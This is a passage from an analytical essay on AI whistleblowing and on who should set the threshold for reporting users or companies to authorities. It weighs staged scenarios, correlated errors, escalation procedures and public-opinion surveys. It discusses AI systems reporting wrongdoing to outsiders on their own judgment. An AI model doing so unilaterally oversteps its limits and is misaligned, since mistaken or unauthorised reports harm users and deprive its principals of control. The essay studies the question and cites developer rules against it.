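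Staged scenarios make it harder for a model to judge when to act. Testers, novelists and curious users invent a large share of the spectacular crimes that models encounter, so even a convincing case is likely to be fictional. Suppose a model met 100 apparent frauds of the same kind and 95 were staged. Even if it reported all five real frauds, it would have to recognise 90 of the staged ones for half its reports to be right. A model that assumed every case was staged would avoid false reports but also ignore the five real frauds.

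Models' mistakes are also correlated. Suppose a misleading set of documents would persuade 5 percent of accountants to report an innocent company, and 1,000 companies have such documents. If each company has its own accountant and the accountants decide independently, they will make about 50 false reports. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, which reacts to the documents the same way every time and has a 5 percent chance of being fooled. It will make either 1,000 false reports or none. The average is still 50, but a regulator would struggle to handle 1,000 at once. Reports from several copies of the model would also look like independent confirmation.

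Few institutions are ready to receive reports from AI models. An investigator can question a human whistleblower, and the European Union's whistleblower directive requires authorities to follow up reports and protects whistleblowers from retaliation. Slavkovik and colleagues say it isn't clear whether this protection covers an engineer who builds a model that reports wrongdoing, or who is liable when the report is false. They also say that companies have little incentive to build such models, and that attackers could use a reporting channel to extract confidential information.

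Slavkovik and colleagues still think that models should sometimes report wrongdoing, but only through a fixed procedure. A model would report first to the company's internal compliance office, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator. It could skip the compliance office in urgent cases, and the case could move to the next body if that office failed to act. The procedure would protect a report only if the model had legitimate access to the information, alleged non-trivial wrongdoing, gave a coherent account that reliable evidence didn't contradict, and used an authorised channel. Investigators would check the report. Sending secrets elsewhere would count as an unauthorised disclosure.

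This procedure answers several objections. Screening should catch some false reports, and starting inside the company makes a mistake less harmful, so the decision rule justifies a lower threshold. But the procedure doesn't define "non-trivial" or "urgent", so two people could both accept it and still disagree about whether a model should go straight to the regulator over a falsified safety test. It also depends on an honest compliance office, but in the cryptocurrency scenario the wrongdoer runs the company.

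The procedure covers only reports about the organisation that makes or deploys a model. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users as exceptions to a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's. Their examples are a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that smells a teenager's marijuana. They favour very strong privacy at home and want governments to decide what such devices may report. Their argument therefore gives little support to a chatbot calling the police about its user.

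They also think that models have a duty not to obstruct human whistleblowers. This is much easier to accept than a duty to report. An agent that refuses to delete evidence accuses nobody, and the company loses very little if the agent has misunderstood the situation. So the agent can reasonably refuse on far weaker evidence than it would need to email a regulator.

### What developers tell their models

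In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it had exhausted other options. For now, though, Anthropic wants Claude to basically rule this out, because it thinks Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still raise its concerns with the people it is working for, or decline to continue.

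OpenAI set a similar rule in its 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The spec prohibited models from pursuing certain goals as ends in themselves, including enforcing laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing.

Both rules avoid having to choose a threshold, because they apply however serious the wrong is. If a company really planned to hide patients' deaths, a model that followed either rule could refuse to help and explain why, but it would leave the decision to tell the regulator to someone at the company. If only the executives responsible see its objection, the regulator may never find out.

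## Whose judgments should set the threshold for an AI system

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models not to report people to outsiders, but both companies report some users themselves. At present, mostly their own staff decide how serious and how likely a wrong must be before the company reports a user. A company could instead base this threshold on another group's judgments.

### The candidates

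A company that reported only crimes could say it wasn't imposing its own morality on anyone, because legislatures publish criminal law in advance and, in a democracy, voters can replace the legislators. But criminal law determines what courts may punish, not what justifies reporting a customer. It prohibits shoplifting, which few people would want a chatbot to report, and it may not prohibit describing violent scenarios to a chatbot over several days. In some countries it also prohibits homosexuality and criticism of the government.

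Even in democracies, legal punishments can be far from what people think wrongs deserve. *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility* (Robinson and Holcomb, 2022) describes an American who got a life sentence under a three-strikes law for a minor fraud. Research participants ranked the case between stealing a microwave and slapping someone at a record store, which they thought deserved sentences of two to four years.

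The general public has a strong claim to set the threshold because anyone could become the victim of a missed attack or the subject of a mistaken report. The main objection is that most people don't know how often such reports are wrong. Their answers also depend on what they know about the offender. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, asked 530 people to compare pairs of offenders. Only 25 percent thought a man who stole a drill deserved more punishment than one who stole a microwave. The share was 81 percent among participants who also read that the drill thief had served time for a similar theft. A company that polled the public would have to decide whether to mention a user's past.

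A bad threshold would harm some people much more than it would harm the average member of the public. They include people whom users threaten, users who write about violence without meaning it, and people in places where police visits often go badly. They also know things that others don't, such as what can happen when officers arrive during a mental health crisis. But their interests conflict. A woman whose ex-husband discusses her with a chatbot may want a warning at a 2 percent risk of violence, while a crime novelist may want the company to be nearly certain. Consulting both doesn't settle how much weight each should get.

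Professionals who assess threats know more than most people about how often threats lead to violence. In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 43 percent trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 15 percent for AI companies. But being good at predicting violence doesn't give someone special authority on how bad a mistaken police visit is. Experts can also disagree widely about where to set a threshold, as experts on child abuse did when they gave thresholds for reasonable suspicion that ranged from 10 to 100 percent.

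The case for letting company staff set the threshold is that they can see whole conversations, know how their detectors perform, and can correct a bad rule within days. But their employer has its own interests and may suffer more from a missed attack than from a mistaken report. The low trust in AI companies is another reason for doubt, although the survey question was about AI in general, not about reporting users.

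A panel of ordinary people chosen by lot could hear from threat assessors, victims' families and people who had received a mistaken police visit. It could also study the false alarm rate before deciding, which poll respondents seldom do. But its verdict may differ from what its members or the public thought beforehand, since deliberation can make groups harsher. Whoever chooses the witnesses and example cases could also influence the result.

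These candidates could divide the task between them, because the decision rule for uncertain cases separates a factual estimate from a value judgment. Suppose threat assessors estimate that 5 in 100 users who write a certain kind of message will attempt violence. A panel could then say how many mistaken reports it would accept for each correct one. If it would accept 24, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 24), or 4 percent, and the company should report these users. The company shouldn't report them if the panel would accept only nine, because the threshold would then be 10 percent.

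This division seems better than letting one group decide everything, since professionals have no special claim to choose the 24 and a panel can't know the 5. The panel would still need expert help to judge how much good a correct report does, because a police visit doesn't always prevent an attack.

### Moral credibility

Paul Robinson has argued for decades that criminal law should, for practical reasons, follow a community's shared intuitions of justice. Courts need witnesses to come forward and jurors to apply the law, and most people obey the law more because of their own morals and what others would think of them than from fear of prison. If courts regularly punish people who don't deserve it or let off people who do, he argues, the law loses moral credibility. People then cooperate less and stop treating a legal ban as a sign that something is wrong.

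Robinson and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 207 people, who read seven real cases, chose a sentence for each, and then learned the actual sentences. About half of the participants saw sentences close to what most people consider fair, and the others saw shocking ones. In one case, a court gave a 19-year-old fifty years in prison for consensual sex with a girl he had reasonably believed to be 18. In another, a serial rapist went unpunished because his father was a diplomat.

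Participants then imagined living under the system that had produced these sentences, and rated whether they would do various things, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The average rating for reporting someone who took an arrowhead from a historic site was 5.65 after the fair sentences and 4.95 after the shocking ones. The averages were 5.40 and 4.32 for handing a gun they had found to the police, and 4.75 and 4.43 for reporting a neighbour who kept too many dogs. The difference for the neighbour could be due to chance.

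So unjust sentences may make people less willing to report others, at least by their own account. But the answers may have other explanations. Someone who finds a gun might avoid the police because she fears an arbitrary system, even if her view of what is right hasn't changed. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that such fears may explain some of their results.

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein object that the cases were extreme and that participants saw seven at once. They instead measured everyday dissatisfaction by asking 530 participants what they thought the maximum sentences for 17 crimes were and what they should be. They then asked how likely participants were to commit offences such as speeding. Dissatisfaction correlated with willingness to break the law at only 0.10 in one group and 0.22 in the other, so it explained about 1 percent of the variation in willingness in the first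 group and 5 percent in the second.

Some evidence also comes from real behaviour. In an experiment by Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler, which Robinson and colleagues cite, 137 students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion. Students with strong pro-choice views who read that the doctor was found guilty were more likely than the others to leave with the experimenters' pen. However, keeping a pen is very different from refusing to help the police.

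Robinson and Holcomb add historical examples such as Prohibition, when many Americans ignored the ban on alcohol and, they argue, became less likely to obey other laws. But so much else changed in those years that it is hard to isolate the effect of moral credibility. In *Empirical Desert and Preventive Justice* (2014), Slobogin's remaining disagreement with Robinson is about how useful a system based on the public's view of desert would be. The evidence suggests it would be somewhat useful, mainly because it would avoid shocking results.

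AI companies also depend on their users' cooperation. Users who think a company reports people unfairly can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no reviewer will see a threat. But companies don't publish a probability at which they call the police, so the public can't object to it. A company's credibility will probably depend on a few well-known cases, such as Tumbler Ridge.

A company also can't rely on a shared intuition about the threshold if people disagree about where it is. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's participants largely agreed on how to rank 12 crimes, with a Kendall's W of 0.84 in one group and 0.82 in the other, but they disagreed on the punishments. In the first group, the range that should include about 95 percent of answers ran from no punishment to four years for stealing a pie. For causing a baby's death in a car, it ran from two weeks in prison to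 the death penalty.

Robinson and Holcomb reply that where people disagree, lawmakers should look for the rule that alienates the fewest of them, because every loss of credibility does some harm, even though there is no point at which the system collapses. A company following this advice probably wouldn't have its AI system report shoplifters or ignore a detailed plan to kill someone. The advice helps much less with the cases in between, where any rule will alienate many people.

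### When the consensus is unjust

A threshold can also be popular and wrong. Some American states punished gay sex until 2003, and an AI system calibrated to public opinion a few decades earlier might have reported gay users to the police. Robinson (2007), in *The Role of Moral Philosophers*, concedes that shared intuitions "might simply be wrong". He thinks moral philosophy can expose such mistakes because it doesn't depend on what a community believes. But he notes that philosophers disagree, for example about whether someone deserves less punishment if the harm he intended doesn't happen. Philosophers can therefore give a company reasons to distrust a popular threshold, but they are unlikely to agree on a replacement.

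Robinson and Holcomb stress that they recommend following public opinion because it reduces crime, not because the public is always right about what people deserve. This clarification does not help someone whom the public wants to treat unjustly.

The danger is probably smallest for core wrongs, since it is hard to imagine a good reason to think that beating strangers is harmless. It is greater when people judge who is dangerous, because prejudice can affect their predictions, as it did among the Danish students. A company could protect users by listing things it will never treat as grounds for a report, such as a user's religion or sexuality, no matter how many people would support reporting them.

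### Turning many answers into one rule

Members of any group a company consults will disagree, so the company needs a rule for combining their answers. Suppose the company shows 100 people four conversations and asks whether it should report the user in each one to the police.

| What the user writes | People in favour | Simple majority | Two-thirds rule | 90 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He will shoot a named person on a set date | 97 | Report | Report | Report |
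| He owns a gun and wants to hurt a named person | 80 | Report | Report | Don't report |
| Violent scenarios over several days, with no target | 55 | Report | Don't report | Don't report |
| He is angry and would like to hit his boss | 20 | Don't report | Don't report | Don't report |

The AI system would report three of the users under a simple majority rule but only one under a 90 percent rule. The 100 people gave the same answers in both cases, so the choice of rule matters as much here as the choice of people.

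Every rule discards some information. A simple majority treats 55 votes out of 100 the same as 97, so it ignores the size of the minority. It also ignores how strongly people feel. If all 100 people rank the cases alike and differ only in their thresholds, majority rule amounts to adopting the threshold of the person in the middle, as Ben was among his friends.

A 90 percent rule would prevent a report even when 89 percent of people favor one. It makes sense if wrongly reporting someone is much worse than wrongly failing to report them. But people may have already taken that difference into account when they answered, and the rule would then count it twice. If the rule required unanimity, one person could stop the company from reporting a planned shooting.

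The company could ask for ratings from 0 to 100 instead of votes, to capture some of the strength of people's views. An average of the ratings doesn't show how much they vary, and a few extreme answers can move it. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but only because it doesn't take into account how far they are from the middle.

Strength of feeling could also justify siding with a minority. Robinson and Holcomb argue that lawmakers may protect the law's credibility better by adopting a minority's strongly held view than a majority's weak preference. If the 55 people who want to report the third user hardly care, and the other 45 would be outraged by a report, a company might reasonably decide not to report him. But if people know that strong feelings count for more, they have a reason to exaggerate their own.

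Overall support can also hide a division between groups. The 55 percent could mean that about 55 percent of every group favours a report. It could also come from two groups of 50 people, one with 90 percent in favour and the other with 20 percent:

(90 + 20) / 2 = 55

In the second situation, an AI system that follows a simple majority rule reports the user even though 80 percent of one group opposes reporting. This matters especially if the same group receives most of the mistaken police visits.

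If two groups are equal in size and overall support is *x* percent, support in the less favourable group can't be lower than 2*x* − 100 percent. Overall support above 75 percent therefore guarantees a majority in both groups. The minimum is 60 percent for the user who owns a gun, so a majority of both groups must favour a report, but it is 10 percent for the user who writes violent scenarios.

A 90 percent rule protects small groups much less than large ones. If ten of the 100 people belong to a religious minority, a report that all ten oppose and everyone else supports would still meet the threshold. Requiring a majority within every group would prevent this, but it would give those ten people the same veto as the other 90, and someone would have to decide which groups count.

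### What AI projects have asked people

Researchers and companies have collected many people's judgments to train or test AI systems. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere published one such method, called jury learning. A model learns from 17,280 people's ratings of 107,620 online comments to predict how each person would rate a new comment. A moderator then chooses what kinds of people should sit on an imaginary jury. When moderators chose their own juries, the verdicts changed for 14 percent of comments. Moderators have to be explicit about whose judgments count, but the jurors never see the comment, so the verdict depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

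The 2023 DICES dataset contains ratings of how safe a chatbot's replies are. One part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, and the other has 350 conversations and 123 American raters. Each conversation has dozens of ratings, and the dataset includes information about the raters, so researchers can check whether an average such as 55 percent combines two groups with opposed judgments.

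PRISM, a 2024 study, recorded the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The ranking of the models depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers favoured statements that different groups of voters supported, using a score that roughly multiplies the groups' levels of support. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 20 percent in the other would score 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while one with 55 percent in both would score about 0.30. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the participants' principles was about as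 capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias.

OpenAI's collective alignment project surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with the spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and rejected or postponed others, so its staff still had the final say.

None of these projects was designed to find out when a company or a model should report a user. DICES, PRISM, Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's survey were mainly about what a chatbot should say. Jury learning comes closer, because removing a comment is a mild intervention against the person who wrote it. But someone who thinks a comment is toxic enough to remove may be appalled if anyone called the police about it.

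*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about using AI against wrongdoers. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 12 out of 100 uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table shows the average ratings for seven of these uses.

| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detecting fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 |
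| Monitoring public spaces for possible crimes | 4.35 |
| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 |
| Automatically issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 |
| Monitoring public spaces for violations of social norms | 3.42 |
| Conducting the first police interrogation of a suspect | 2.46 |
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |

People seem more willing to let AI look for wrongdoing than decide what happens to the wrongdoer. A chatbot that flags a threat for a person to read might therefore be more acceptable than one that calls the police itself. But the study didn't cover a chatbot reporting its own user, which people might see as a betrayal of trust, unlike scanning bank transactions.

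Differences between the uses accounted for only about 37 percent of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people and from how they reacted to particular uses. Each use had about 70 ratings, so the averages were fairly stable, but a company that set a threshold from those averages would overlook a lot of disagreement.

Anthropic's survey, the largest recent one, took place in late 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Its published results cover people's hopes and fears about AI and whom they trust to make decisions about it, but not when a company should act against a user. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, so it could add questions about that.

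A more useful study would show people specific conversations, state how likely violence is, and ask separately about a crisis message, a ban and a police report. It would also tell them how many mistaken reports to expect. Otherwise, two people could both support reporting "threats" while one assumed nearly every report would be right and the other assumed most would be wrong.

### Responding without a single threshold

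A company could require less agreement for milder actions, for example 90 percent support for a police report and a simple majority for a message offering help. It would have to ask people about each action separately. Of the 100 people who considered the user who wrote violent scenarios, 55 favoured a police report, but perhaps 95 would favour offering him a crisis line.

Milder actions don't always work, as the ban on the Tumbler Ridge account showed. They can also do a lot of harm in total because companies can use them freely. In the earlier example, the detector flagged about 100,000 harmless conversations, and the lenient team reported 1,000 of them. If the company sent a warning in every flagged conversation, and a mistaken warning did one hundredth as much harm as a mistaken report, the mistaken warnings together would do as much harm as the 1,000 reports.

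The company could also set different thresholds in different places. Suppose the two groups with 90 and 20 percent in favour of a report live in different countries. Reporting such users everywhere goes against the wishes of 45 of the 100 people, and reporting them nowhere goes against the wishes of 55. Reporting them only in the first country goes against the wishes of 15 people, five in that country and ten in the second.

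Local thresholds work much less well when the groups that disagree live in the same place. Even when they live in different countries, a user in one may threaten someone in the other, and the company would have to decide whose threshold applies. Local thresholds can also further harm people their society already mistreats, such as gay users in a country that punishes homosexuality. A company could limit this harm by adjusting its threshold only for wrongs it would also report somewhere else. It would also need to survey people in each country, because AI models underestimate how much societies differ.

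Passing difficult cases to a human reviewer lets someone consider the context and gives users a person to hold responsible. But it also means users lose some privacy, and it takes time, which could be dangerous if an attack is imminent. Nor does it remove the disagreement. If reviewers are as divided as the 100 people, a user who writes violent scenarios has a 55 percent chance of being assigned a reviewer who would send the police.

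Having three reviewers vote helps less than one might expect. If each independently favours a report with probability *p*, the probability that at least two of them do is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For the user who owns a gun, this raises the chance of a report from 80 to about 90 percent. For the angry employee, it lowers the chance from 20 to about 10 percent. For the user who writes violent scenarios, it raises the chance only from 55 to about 57 percent, so whether he is reported still depends largely on luck. The company could treat such users more consistently by deciding in advance how to handle this kind of case and giving every reviewer the same examples. Reviewers would then mainly judge whether a new conversation resembles the examples, and could pass it to a more senior colleague if it doesn't.
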